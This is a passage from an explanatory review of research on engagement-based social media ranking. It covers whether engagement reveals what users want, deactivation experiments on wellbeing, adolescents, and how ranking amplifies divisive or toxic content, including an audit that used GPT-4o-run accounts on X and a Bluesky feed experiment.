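Likes and reposts matched people's values about as well as their choice of accounts did. Replies hardly matched at all, and for Democrats the relationship was slightly negative, probably because people often reply to disagree. X's 2023 and 2026 code both gave a predicted reply much more weight than a predicted like. If someone argues with a post and the system learns that they are likely to reply to similar posts, it will show them more to argue with. Young people interviewed for *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* similarly said that platforms treated their curiosity, concern,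 disagreement and even attempts to support other people as interest.

Stanford University (2026) summarises the research as showing that people seek content that fits their values but react to content that provokes or offends them. The figures for likes and reposts don't support such a general statement, and replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded actions, or about 65. The sample is also small, with 961 actions by 149 people. Epstein and colleagues say that researchers still need to test the explanation causally.

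A mismatch between a feed and a user's values is also weaker evidence than a mismatch between the feed and what the user wants to see in it. Someone may care about kindness above all and still use X to follow crime news. People may also rank caring highly on a values questionnaire because they think they should.

### Hiding toxic posts

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) hid the kind of posts that people say in surveys they dislike, to see how people would behave without them. They recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install a browser extension that recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group for six weeks, without telling them. It hid anything that software predicted at least three in ten readers would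 call toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough that it might make someone leave a discussion. Hiding this text, which made up 7% of posts, comments and replies, cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

People engaged less as a result. An index of time spent, posts viewed, reactions, clicks and similar measures fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Daily time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes, or about 9%, and people saw 27% fewer advertisements there and 6% fewer on Twitter. The posts and comments they wrote became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter.

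A company that ran this experiment as an A/B test and judged it by engagement would have restored the toxic posts. Under revealed preference, users who spend less time on a feed are assumed to like it less. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues give the counterexample of someone who hates coming across toxic posts but can't resist reading the comments underneath. More toxicity makes that person engage more but enjoy the feed less.

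The field experiment can't show how many users are like that. People in the treated group spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly social media such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. They may have looked there for the arguments they were missing, or the feeds may have held their attention less well and left them with more time for other sites. The participants were also heavy desktop users, who may not be typical.

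### Why survey answers can mislead too

A defender of engagement can accept all of these findings and still doubt that stated preferences are a better guide, because people may answer surveys as the reader they would like to be. In *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content*, a survey of 511 Americans, respondents believed that divisive posts go viral and thought they shouldn't. But asking what should go viral is partly asking what is good for other people, and someone can sincerely want less gossip in the world and still enjoy reading it.

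Surveys also produce far less data than engagement does. Kleinberg and colleagues say the difference is orders of magnitude, and suggest using survey answers to check whether engagement is a good guide for a given feed instead of ranking posts directly by those answers. A company that ranked only by stated preference would have to guess what most of its users thought of most posts, and would probably base those guesses on engagement.

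People may also value content they would not defend. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, hid toxic posts again, this time on Facebook, X and Reddit, and asked 664 people about their mental health. After six weeks, anxiety and depression symptoms were 0.15 SD worse and loneliness was 0.34 SD higher among people who had toxic posts hidden from their feeds. Hiding a similar share of posts at random had no such effect, so disruption to the feed does not explain the harm. The harm was greater for people who saw more posts from acquaintances than from large accounts. Most of the hidden political posts with a recognisable side came from the user's own side.

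Participants may have felt lonelier because a friend's rude posts still carried news of the friend. If asked beforehand, many would probably have said they wanted fewer rude posts, without expecting to feel lonelier. The result surprised the researchers too, and it comes from a single working paper about people who use social media on a desktop computer, so it needs replicating. Still, it undermines the assumption that when people's behaviour conflicts with their stated wishes, the behaviour must be the mistake.

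### Telling a mistake from a taste

A click counts as a mistake here if the user would have chosen differently with more time to think or better information. If they would still have clicked, it reflects their taste, even if they would rather not admit it. Click records look the same in both cases, but researchers can change the conditions of the choice and see whether people still make it.

Researchers can ask people to put a price on what they see. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues showed some respondents more toxic posts than others. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%, although they earned nothing by doing so. The researchers then asked how much money respondents would want to read similar posts in a future task. There were signs that people wanted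 more to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one. They didn't want more to read a post that was profane but not hateful, and they found it more entertaining than a milder version. These results suggest that people open the comments on profane posts because they enjoy them, but may do so on hateful posts even though they would rather not read them.

The evidence on toxic posts is only suggestive. In the abstract of a May 2026 revision of their paper, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues still report that toxic posts arouse curiosity, but they no longer state that engagement and welfare don't necessarily align.

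Another test would be to let people choose in advance. Suppose someone has spent a few weeks with each of two feeds, one full of celebrity gossip, and must choose on Sunday which to have for the coming week. If they pick the gossip, they like it, whatever they say in surveys. If they pick the other feed and then spend Monday evening searching for gossip, they look more like the guest with the chips. A company could learn something similar from how many users switch on reminders to take a break, and whether that number grows as the company optimises for engagement.

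Neither test would reveal mistakes caused by missing information. A reader who believes a false story may sincerely say, when asked, that they want more like it. *The Missing Link* points out that users can't express a preference for qualities they can't see, such as whether anyone has fact-checked a post. A platform could show this information to a random half of its users and compare what the two groups click on. If the informed group clicks on fewer unchecked stories, some of the other group's clicks were mistakes.

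## Whether engagement ranking serves users' wellbeing

People can want something, even after thinking it over, and be no better off for getting it. So even if engagement did reveal what users want, the case for ranking by it would still depend on the second premise, that users are better off when a feed gives them what they want.

There is much more evidence on how using a platform affects people than on how engagement ranking affects those who stay. Researchers have studied the effects of use by paying users to leave a platform for a few weeks. Someone who feels better after leaving Instagram may have been harmed by engagement ranking, or by seeing their friends' holidays, which a chronological feed would also show them.

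The answers also depend on what researchers measure. Momentary mood is how a person feels right now, while life satisfaction is their judgement of how their life is going overall. Studies of mental health usually ask about symptoms over recent weeks, such as hopelessness or constant worry. These measures often change together, but a sleep-deprived new parent may be in a terrible mood and still be more satisfied with life than ever.

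A feed could therefore affect only mood. In Milli and colleagues' audit, for example, Twitter users reported their emotional reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may have worn off within minutes. Most experiments on leaving social media measure something between mood and mental health, such as how often people have felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past few weeks.

### Paying people to leave

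Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much money they would want for deactivating their accounts for four weeks, then randomly assigned some of them to do so before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who deactivated spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. Their subjective wellbeing, an index that included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety, improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. After the experiment ended, they used Facebook much less than they had before.

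Participants had wanted money to give up Facebook, even though using it made them feel slightly worse on average. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*, the price they wanted for staying off fell by 14% after four weeks away. Part of the original price may have reflected habit or a wrong guess about life without Facebook. But most of it remained, and Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues conclude that Facebook still provides substantial consumer surplus, the value users get from a product beyond what they pay for it. A defender of engagement could say that people value things other than feeling good. Someone may want to follow the news even if it makes them anxious, and the participants who left Facebook did know less about it.

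Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, ran a much larger version before the 2020 presidential election. They worked with researchers at Meta, which could not block the results. The participants were 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week.

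People who quit Facebook for an experiment may report feeling better because they think they are supposed to. In this experiment the comparison group also quit, but for a shorter time, so that expectation should have affected both groups to some degree. This was a clever design, but it means the results describe the effect of five additional weeks away rather than the effect of leaving.

| Improvement after deactivation | Facebook | Instagram |
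|---|---|---|
| Overall emotional state | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |
| More happiness | 0.064 SD | 0.044 SD |
| Less depression | 0.039 SD | 0.026 SD |
| Less anxiety | 0.028 SD | 0.024 SD |

An improvement of 0.060 SD would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile. The average effect was equivalent to about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve wellbeing by an average of 0.27 SD, so leaving Facebook had about 22% of the effect of a typical treatment, and leaving Instagram about 15%. (The paper prints these two percentages in the reverse order.) The overall Facebook result remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for having tested 61 outcomes, but the Instagram result did not.

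Some participants also let the researchers track which apps they used. The Facebook group spent 37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, but only 9 fewer minutes on phone apps overall. The Instagram group moved all 20 minutes it gave up on Instagram to other apps, including TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and Twitter, so more time offline can't explain why they felt better, if they did. The experiment compared Instagram with whatever replaced it. Several of the replacements also rank by engagement, and no group in the experiment went without engagement-ranked feeds.

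The participants were also unusual. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to leave could not take part, which probably excluded the people who valued the platforms most. The election's effect on the results is less worrying than it might seem. Although political news makes many people miserable, the benefit of leaving was not significantly larger for participants who were more involved in politics.

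Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues found seven earlier experiments, including the 2018 one, in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The estimated effect on wellbeing was positive in all seven, ranging from 0.02 SD among 151 people to 0.47 SD among 140. The precision-weighted average was 0.11 SD. The two new experiments are far larger than any of these and found smaller effects, so the average adult who leaves Facebook for a few weeks probably feels slightly better.

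### Collective traps

The price at which someone would leave a platform can mislead even if they have perfect self-control and know exactly what leaving would be like. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) ran experiments with real payments among more than 1,000 American college students. On average, TikTok users wanted $59 to deactivate their accounts while other students kept theirs, but would pay $28 to have other students deactivate along with them. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10.

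Suppose that a campus where nobody has the app is worth zero to a student. The averages then imply these values:

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the app | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone has it, including you | −$28 | −$10 |
| Everyone has it except you | −$87 | −$57 |

A student acting alone can choose only between the last two rows, and is right to keep the app. Every student reasons this way, so they all end up in the middle row, although they would prefer the top one. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a trap. It arises because the app makes life worse for people who don't use it, for example by moving jokes and invitations to a place where they can't see them.

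Economists usually infer that a product benefits its users if they would have to be paid to give it up. That inference compares using the product with giving it up while others keep using it, not with a world where the product doesn't exist. Retention has the same weakness as a measure of value. A student who opens TikTok every day for a year may be making a deliberate, well-informed choice each time and still be worse off than if TikTok did not exist. An A/B test can't detect this either, because the friends of users in both groups still have the app.

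These are averages for students at American colleges, and people elsewhere may depend less on what everyone around them is using. Some students may also have been willing to pay because they think TikTok is bad for other people rather than for themselves. The trap concerns the existence of the app, so it could arise even with a chronological feed, as long as everybody's friends were on the app.

The result also affects how to interpret the deactivation experiments, because each participant left while nearly everyone they knew stayed. The measured effect therefore includes the downside of missing out, and a group of friends who left together might benefit more. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues acknowledge that the effects could differ if many people deactivated at once.

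### Meta's own deactivation study

Meta ran another deactivation study, called Project Mercury, with the survey company Nielsen in 2020. It became public in November 2025 through a court filing by American school districts suing the company. According to internal documents quoted in the Reuters report *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filing alleges that Meta then called off further work and attributed the findings to the "existing media narrative" about the company, while an employee privately insisted that they were valid. Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, replied that the company had stopped the study because its methodology was flawed.

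Media coverage could in principle bias the result, because people who have read that Facebook makes them unhappy may expect to feel better without it, and participants know they have quit. But this objection applies to every deactivation experiment, and the large election study still found an improvement after taking steps to limit the problem. Meta's researchers were therefore probably right about the direction of the effect. The quoted summary doesn't give the effect's size, which would be more useful to know, since a company could truthfully describe an effect of 0.06 SD in the same words.

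One side selected the documents in the filing. In the same year, Meta was helping outside academics run the larger experiment and had agreed that it could not stop them from publishing, which makes simple concealment a less convincing explanation. But those academics did not publish their findings on emotional state until 2025, so for about five years Meta's staff had evidence on the question that the public did not.

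### What the ranking itself does

Facebook may have harmed some of its users before it had a feed to rank. It reached American colleges one after another in 2004 and 2005, so Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, could compare students who had access with students who did not yet have it. They estimate that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues note that there was no news feed at the time, so engagement ranking can't have caused that decline. At least some of the harm from a social network can therefore come from other things, such as seeing how much fun others seem to be having.

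To isolate the effect of ranking, an experiment has to keep people on a platform and change only how it orders or selects posts. Two recent field experiments that did this found no effect on wellbeing.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one lowered wellbeing by an estimated 0.033 standard deviations, and switching the other way lowered it by an estimated 0.010, but either difference could easily be due to chance.

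The result for people who started on the algorithmic feed is the more informative of the two. Only about 1,200 people started on the chronological feed. For them, the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) for switching to the algorithm that runs from about 0.10 SD worse to 0.04 SD better. The algorithm could therefore have harmed these users as much as leaving Facebook helped people in 2018. About 3,800 people started on the algorithmic feed, and the interval for switching them to the chronological feed is narrower, from roughly 0.05 SD worse to 0.03 SD better. For the average person already using X's algorithm, a few weeks of the chronological feed therefore probably brings less than half the benefit that people got from leaving Facebook in 2020.

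This study still compares two particular feeds, each with its own faults. If the algorithm makes people both angrier and happier, as the Twitter audit suggests, the two effects could cancel out in a general measure of wellbeing. People who switched the algorithm off also kept following the accounts it had led them to, so part of its influence stayed in their feeds.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit during and after the 2024 presidential campaign. It measured wellbeing with the WHO-5, a short questionnaire that asks how often in the past two weeks people have felt cheerful, calm, active, well rested and interested in their daily lives. The average effect across the five rankings was −0.003 SD (95% confidence interval about −0.04 to +0.03), and no individual ranking had a significant effect.

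The experiment changed only a small part of what people saw, so its apparently precise estimate of zero doesn't rule out a benefit from better ranking. It used a browser extension on desktop computers, where participants averaged about 8.5 minutes a day on the three sites. More than half of them had reported spending over 90 minutes a day on social media. If a better ranking of all 90 minutes would raise someone's wellbeing by 0.1 SD, and the benefit is proportional to time, then improving 8.5 of those minutes would raise it by about 0.009 SD. The experiment had almost no chance of detecting an effect that small.

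The researchers also designed four of the alternative rankings to reduce polarisation and the fifth to increase knowledge of the news, rather than to improve wellbeing. Participants reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 SD, on an index of whether they had recently made a meaningful connection on a platform, learned something useful there, or seen something that affected them badly or seemed bad for the world. The decline was largest for the ranking that added news and the one that added posts challenging political stereotypes. Apparently people's experience of a feed can get a little worse without any visible change in how they feel about their days. These results don't rule out a benefit from a ranking built to improve wellbeing.

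A test of engagement ranking has to be very large because the effect is probably small. If leaving Facebook improves people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and ranking is responsible for half of the harm, fixing the ranking would improve it by 0.03. A simple experiment with two equal groups would need about 35,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that. Asking the same people about their wellbeing before and after would reduce the number considerably, but it would still be large for outside researchers.

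A platform that already keeps some users on a roughly chronological feed could survey them and a comparison group about how they have been feeling. This would cost very little, and the platform would learn more than outsiders can from a browser extension.

In Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' 2026 experiment, hiding toxic posts made people feel worse. This is the main evidence that changing a feed can noticeably affect mental health. The harm was more than twice as large as the improvement from leaving Facebook in 2020, but the experiment was small, so the true effect may well be smaller. If the effect is real, it suggests that a feed can have good and bad effects that largely offset each other, and that removing the posts people complain about may also remove some of the good effects.

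Engagement ranking probably has little effect on the average adult's wellbeing over a few weeks or months, compared with the alternatives researchers have tested. The experiments are too short to reveal much about effects that build up over years. The second premise is that engagement ranking makes users better off, and the experiments don't show that either. A platform that chose its ranking for its users' sake would expect to see some benefit to them, but so far nobody outside the companies has found one.

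### The passive-use hypothesis

Facebook justified its 2018 switch partly by citing research suggesting that passive use of social media makes people feel worse and active use makes them feel better. If that were true in general, a ranking that got people to comment instead of only reading would be good for them.

Later reviews have not supported such a general claim. Valkenburg, van Driel and Beyens (2022) examined 40 survey studies in *The Associations of Active and Passive Social Media Use with Well-being* and found that most did not show the expected pattern. Godard and Holtzman (2024) combined 141 studies in *Are Active and Passive Social Media Use Related to Mental Health, Wellbeing, and Social Support Outcomes?* and found that most associations were negligible. The clearest exception was that people who used social media actively also reported more social support online, but this finding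 is nearly circular because active use includes talking to others.

The categories of active and passive use are probably too broad. Scrolling includes both reading a sister's news and comparing oneself with strangers, and commenting includes both congratulating a friend and insulting a stranger. In *Do Social Networking Sites Influence Well-Being?*, Verduyn, Gugushvili and Kross (2022) proposed a more detailed version of the hypothesis, in which the effects also depend on what people look at and how they interact. Verduyn and Kross had worked on the original research on passive use.

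The reviews do not refute the hypothesis, because most of the studies they cover are correlational. For example, loneliness may lead people to scroll more. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues reanalyzed their Facebook and Instagram experiments without using the random assignment. Comparing heavy users with light users and following the same people over time both gave misleading estimates. The errors ran in unpredictable directions, and some estimates had the wrong sign.

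Ginsberg and Burke reported in 2017 that exchanges with close friends are associated with feeling better, and this narrower finding has held up best. The case for rewarding comments in general is even weaker than it was in 2018.

### Adolescents and vulnerable users

A small average effect can include large effects on a few people. An average improvement of 0.06 SD from leaving Facebook could mean that everyone feels very slightly better, or that one person in 20 improves by 1.2 SD and the rest don't change. In the second case, the platform would be seriously harming a minority, but the average would make it look nearly harmless.

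Researchers have looked for such groups, with mixed results. In the 2018 experiment, leaving Facebook helped people more if they were already unhappy. The much larger 2020 experiment found no significant difference of that kind. It did find that women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 SD, while the estimates for young men and for older users of both sexes were less than half as large. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the differences among the four groups narrowly missed statistical significance. But critics of Instagram had been most worried about young women, which makes a fluke somewhat less likely.

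The experiment did not include anyone under 18, so the dispute about adolescents is largely about how to interpret weaker evidence. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that social media is a major cause of the decline in teenage girls' mental health, while another psychologist, Candice Odgers, argues that the evidence doesn't show this. Among Americans aged 18 to 24, scores on a standard measure of psychological distress worsened by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022. The estimated effect of leaving Instagram at that age is about 17% as large, but five weeks without one app can't show how much of a 14-year change social media caused.

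Two recent studies that followed young people over time reached different conclusions. Nagata and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence*, tracked nearly 12,000 American children from the age of 9 or 10. When a child's use of social media rose above their own average, their depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, while a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. Cheng and colleagues at the University of Manchester followed about 25,000 English pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years, and found no sign that heavier use, whether chatting or scrolling, led to later symptoms of anxiety or depression. Following the same child over time removes the influence of fixed differences between children, but not of things that change, such as a new school or a falling-out with friends. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues' check on such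 methods is a good reason not to put much weight on either result alone.

None of this evidence separates the effect of ranking from that of the rest of a platform. An internal Meta study reported by Reuters in October 2025 comes closer. The researchers surveyed 1,149 teenagers about how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, then examined what Instagram had shown them over three months. Content that the researchers considered close to promoting eating disorders made up 10.5% of what the 223 teenagers who felt bad most often saw, compared with 3.3% for the others.

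The researchers cautioned that they could not determine the direction of cause and effect. Teenagers who already feel bad about their bodies may look for such posts, or linger on them, and an engagement-based system would then supply more. Engagement ranking should be expected to produce this pattern either way, because predicting what a person will stop to look at does not require distinguishing helpful fascination from harmful fascination. Stone told Reuters that the study showed Meta's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and making its products safer.

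Australia may soon provide better evidence about social media platforms, though not about ranking. On December 10, 2025, it began requiring social media companies to prevent people under 16 from having accounts. Nowak (2026) writes in *What can we learn from Australia’s social media ban for teens?* that the ban came without clear evidence that the apps harm most adolescents. Jeff Hancock of Stanford University, whose laboratory is helping the Australian government evaluate the ban, says teenagers could lose contact with a football team or a grandmother, and some could lose a small business.

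Because the ban covers a whole age group at once, it could in principle test whether teenagers are in the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found among college students. If they are, they should miss the apps less when their friends don't have them either. But only one in four teenagers planned to stop using social media when the ban began. If most of the others have found a way round it, the quarter who complied will be in the worst position in the table, without the app while their friends still have it.

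## Whether engagement ranking spreads divisive content

The third premise in the case for engagement is that what is good for individual users is also good for society. Critics most often object that engagement ranking spreads divisive content, such as posts that attack a political party or set one social group against another. This objection is about which posts people see. Finding out whether those posts change anyone's opinion of the other side requires different evidence, because a feed could double the number of political insults it shows to people who stopped reacting to them years ago.

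### Amplified compared with what

Amplification is the extra exposure that a ranking gives to some kind of content, compared with a baseline. Researchers often express it as

amplification = (share of views under the ranking ÷ share of views under the baseline) − 1

so 0% means no difference and 100% means twice the exposure. The result can depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose that 12 of every 100 posts in a user's engagement-based feed are divisive. This user follows a few political accounts that post all day, so a chronological feed would show even more.

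| Baseline | Divisive posts per 100 | Amplification by the engagement-based feed |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 15 | −20% |
| Random posts from the whole platform | 6 | +100% |
| Posts the user would choose | 8 | +50% |

The platform could truthfully say that its ranking reduces divisive content by a fifth, and a critic using a different baseline could truthfully say that the ranking doubles it. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *Making Amplification Measurable*, argue that no baseline is neutral and that researchers should preferably compare several. A chronological baseline shows what would change if the company switched ranking off. A baseline of random posts shows how far the feed departs from what people write, and one based on the user's own choices shows whether the feed gives them what they want.

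A chronological baseline can also hide past favouritism. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* demonstrates this with a simulation of 100 accounts whose interests all come from the same distribution. The ranking gives some accounts an unearned boost, and each user has a 5% chance of following any account it shows them. After 50 rounds, the favoured accounts have so many followers that they fill the chronological feeds too. If the ranking then gives them only a small boost, they appear to get less exposure than they should, and even a very large boost looks like almost no amplification.

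Other baselines miss different effects. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) compared what X showed partisan test accounts with what it showed politically balanced ones. Left-leaning accounts saw more from left-leaning users and less from right-leaning users, and right-leaning accounts saw the reverse. This comparison is a reasonable way to detect personalisation, but its result would not change if X doubled the amount of politics in everybody's feed.

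### Why shares are not enough

Posts that express outrage often get many shares, but share counts alone don't show whether an algorithm amplified them. Suppose an outraged post gets 30 shares and a calm one gets 10. The platform may have shown each post to 1,000 people, with 3% of them sharing the outraged post and 1% the calm one. Or it may have shown the outraged post to 3,000 people and the calm one to 1,000, with 1% sharing each. Only in the second case did the ranking favour outrage. In the first, the outraged post would probably have spread further in a chronological feed too, because people can reshare posts there.

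To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know how many people saw each post, which platforms seldom publish. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* analysed posts by members of Congress from 2007 to 2019, but could not separate engagement from exposure without view counts. More than 70% of its data came from before Twitter ranked its feed, so most of the differences it found can't be due to ranking.

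Stray and colleagues define amplification as the difference in what people see under two algorithms when user behaviour is held constant. Holding behaviour constant is hard to do because a new ranking also changes how people behave, and in some experiments users took three to six months to adapt.

### Twitter's chronological control group

When Twitter began ranking its home feed by machine learning in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological feed. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) compared this group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. They counted how many people in each group saw tweets from 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020.

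The ranked feed increased the reach of every major party, in some cases to more than three times that in the chronological feed. In six of the seven countries, it increased the reach of the largest mainstream right-wing party more than that of the largest left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where reach rose by 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain, it rose by 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. In Germany, the seventh country, the difference was not significant.

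Yet individual right-wing politicians did not gain significantly more than left-wing ones. Both results can be true because a party's reach counts each person once, however many of its politicians they see. Suppose two politicians from the same party each reach 100 people, with no overlap, and the ranked feed doubles each audience to 200. The party's reach stays at 200 if both politicians now reach the same people, but doubles to 400 if their audiences still don't overlap.

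Huszár and colleagues also tested the common belief that algorithms favour the extremes. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less from ranking than moderate parties in the same country. By one set of media bias ratings, the ranked feed favoured partisan American news outlets over centrist ones. By a second set, outlets on the partisan left gained relatively little.

These results are grouped by speaker, so they don't distinguish a legislator's insults from announcements about road repairs. They also don't explain why right-wing parties gained more. If those parties' followers liked and replied more often, a formula that ignored politics would still have favoured them. The comparison probably understates the effect of ranking, since users in the chronological group saw posts that people with ranked feeds had reshared.

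### What X showed to accounts run by AI

More recent audits have examined the content of the posts. Milli and colleagues' audit found more partisanship and more hostility towards the other side in Twitter's engagement-based feed than in a chronological one. But real users differ in many ways that affect what a platform shows them. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) tried to control behaviour by having the language model GPT-4o run 1,120 accounts on X in November 2024. Each account followed one of 14 written personas, based on census data and a survey of political types. For every post, the model decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

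Each account used X's "For You" feed for half its sessions and the chronological feed for the other half. The "For You" feed contained more posts that were toxic, political or right-leaning. It also contained more polarising posts, which Morosini and colleagues defined as posts that separate people into groups and present the groups as in moral conflict. It did not contain significantly more left-leaning posts overall, and it showed right-leaning accounts fewer of them than the chronological feed did.

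This design keeps the user's behaviour the same across both feeds, but the behaviour is artificial. The instructions nudged the model to take some action at least once every five posts, so that X had enough to learn from. Most people probably react much less often. The audit also covers everything X did to choose posts, including recommending accounts the user didn't follow, so it can't show how much of the difference came from ranking by engagement.

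The direction of amplification can also depend on the reader. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* found that Twitter amplified tweets from far-left accounts by about 22% among the far-left participants who followed them. The same participants saw about 11% less from the right-leaning accounts they followed, though the true effect could be zero. The 22% estimate is also uncertain because the audit had only 51 far-left participants, and the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 43%.

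### An experiment on Bluesky

William Brady of Northwestern University and his colleagues could isolate the effect of ranking better because they built the algorithms themselves. Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, lets outsiders create feeds for its users. The researchers recruited 2,000 American Bluesky users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed them in chronological order. The third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of people who post very often and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026).

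According to a summary of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the engagement-based feed contained 5.1% more "intergroup, moralized and emotional" content than the chronological feed before the election and 23.1% more afterwards. The researchers had expected this kind of content to attract attention. The difference was much larger for some categories, with as much as 79.2% more moral outrage and 57.3% more political content after the election. The engagement-based feed also contained 13% to 17% more toxic content and less positive emotional content.

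These percentages are easier to interpret alongside how common the content was to begin with. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts included political language, almost 16% had intergroup, moral or emotional content, and 6% were toxic. If the chronological feeds had the same mix, the engagement-based feed would have had these amounts after the election:

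| Content | Chronological feed, posts per 100 | Engagement-based feed, posts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 24 | 38 |
| Intergroup, moral or emotional | 16 | 20 |
| Toxic | 6 | 7 |

The engagement-based feed would therefore have been much more political but only slightly more toxic. One extra toxic post in every hundred is easy to miss in one sitting, but someone who sees 200 posts a day would see about 700 more toxic posts a year.

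The feeds also affected what participants believed about other people. After the election, those with the engagement-based feed estimated other people's dislike of the opposing party about 4.5 points higher on the survey's scale, and dislike of their own party about 3.5 points higher. In Brady's words, they came to think that their network "really doesn't like the other political side". These perceptions could change even if nobody's own feelings did.

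Participants with the engagement-based feed were also about 5 points less accurate in judging how acceptable other users found toxic political posts. Published accounts differ on the direction of the error. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts. According to Kellogg Insight and the paper's summary, users instead overestimated how much others disapproved. Brady's explanation in Kellogg Insight is that toxic posts often start arguments, which readers may take as a sign that the community disapproves.

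The diversified feed had about 6% to 7% less intergroup, moral and emotional content than the engagement-based feed, and less toxicity. Kellogg Insight presents the lower toxicity as a by-product of limiting extreme users. But if the algorithm also filtered out toxic posts, as Northwestern University and the summary describe, some of the reduction came directly from the filter. Participants with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more after the election than those with the engagement-based feed did.

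This is the clearest evidence that ranking by engagement itself increases exposure to outrage and politics. Its main weakness is that the researchers tested their own imitation of the engagement-based algorithms that large platforms use. A company with far more data and different weights might produce a better or worse feed. Bluesky's users also lean left, and an election is an unusually political time. Like most A/B tests, the experiment couldn't measure how people who post would adapt to the ranking.

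### How a few users can influence everyone's feed

The engagement-based feed showed people more toxic posts even though only 13.6% of participants ever engaged with such posts. The top 5%, about 100 people, accounted for 75% of that engagement. An algorithm that learns from engagement can therefore learn mostly from a small, unusual group and use the results to rank everyone's feeds.

Germano and colleagues had described a similar loop in their model of the 2018 Facebook change, in which people with extreme views like and share more and so have more influence over what others see. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) measured the behaviour behind the loop and then ran the loop with real people. Two researchers worked on both papers.

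In the first experiment, 432 Americans chose one of ten news items about the same event, each labelled to show whether its source was on the left, in the centre or on the right. They then said whether they would like or share the article. Although the order was random, people clicked on each position about 1.09 times as often as the one below it, which makes the first item about 2.2 times as likely to get a click as the tenth, other things being equal. People also favoured articles that matched their own views. Those on the extreme left liked or shared about 50% of what they clicked on and those on the extreme right about 47%, compared with 30% to 40% for everyone else.

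These differences are smaller than one might expect from the loop. Suppose a like or share adds 100 to an article's popularity and a click adds 1. Counting any like or share that follows, a click by someone on the extreme left adds 51 on average, and a click by someone who likes or shares 35% of the time adds 36. The first person has about 1.4 times as much influence as the second. The corresponding ratio in the theoretical example from Germano and colleagues' model was almost ten.

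In the second experiment, each of 1,534 participants saw rankings shaped by earlier participants' choices, on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. One version counted only clicks and showed everyone the same list. The other gave likes and shares a weight of 100 and kept separate rankings for people on the left, in the centre and on the right. In the second version, people on the left and right clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side, and less often on centrist ones. In the list shown to right-leaning participants, extreme-right articles rose from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2. People in the centre did not change significantly.

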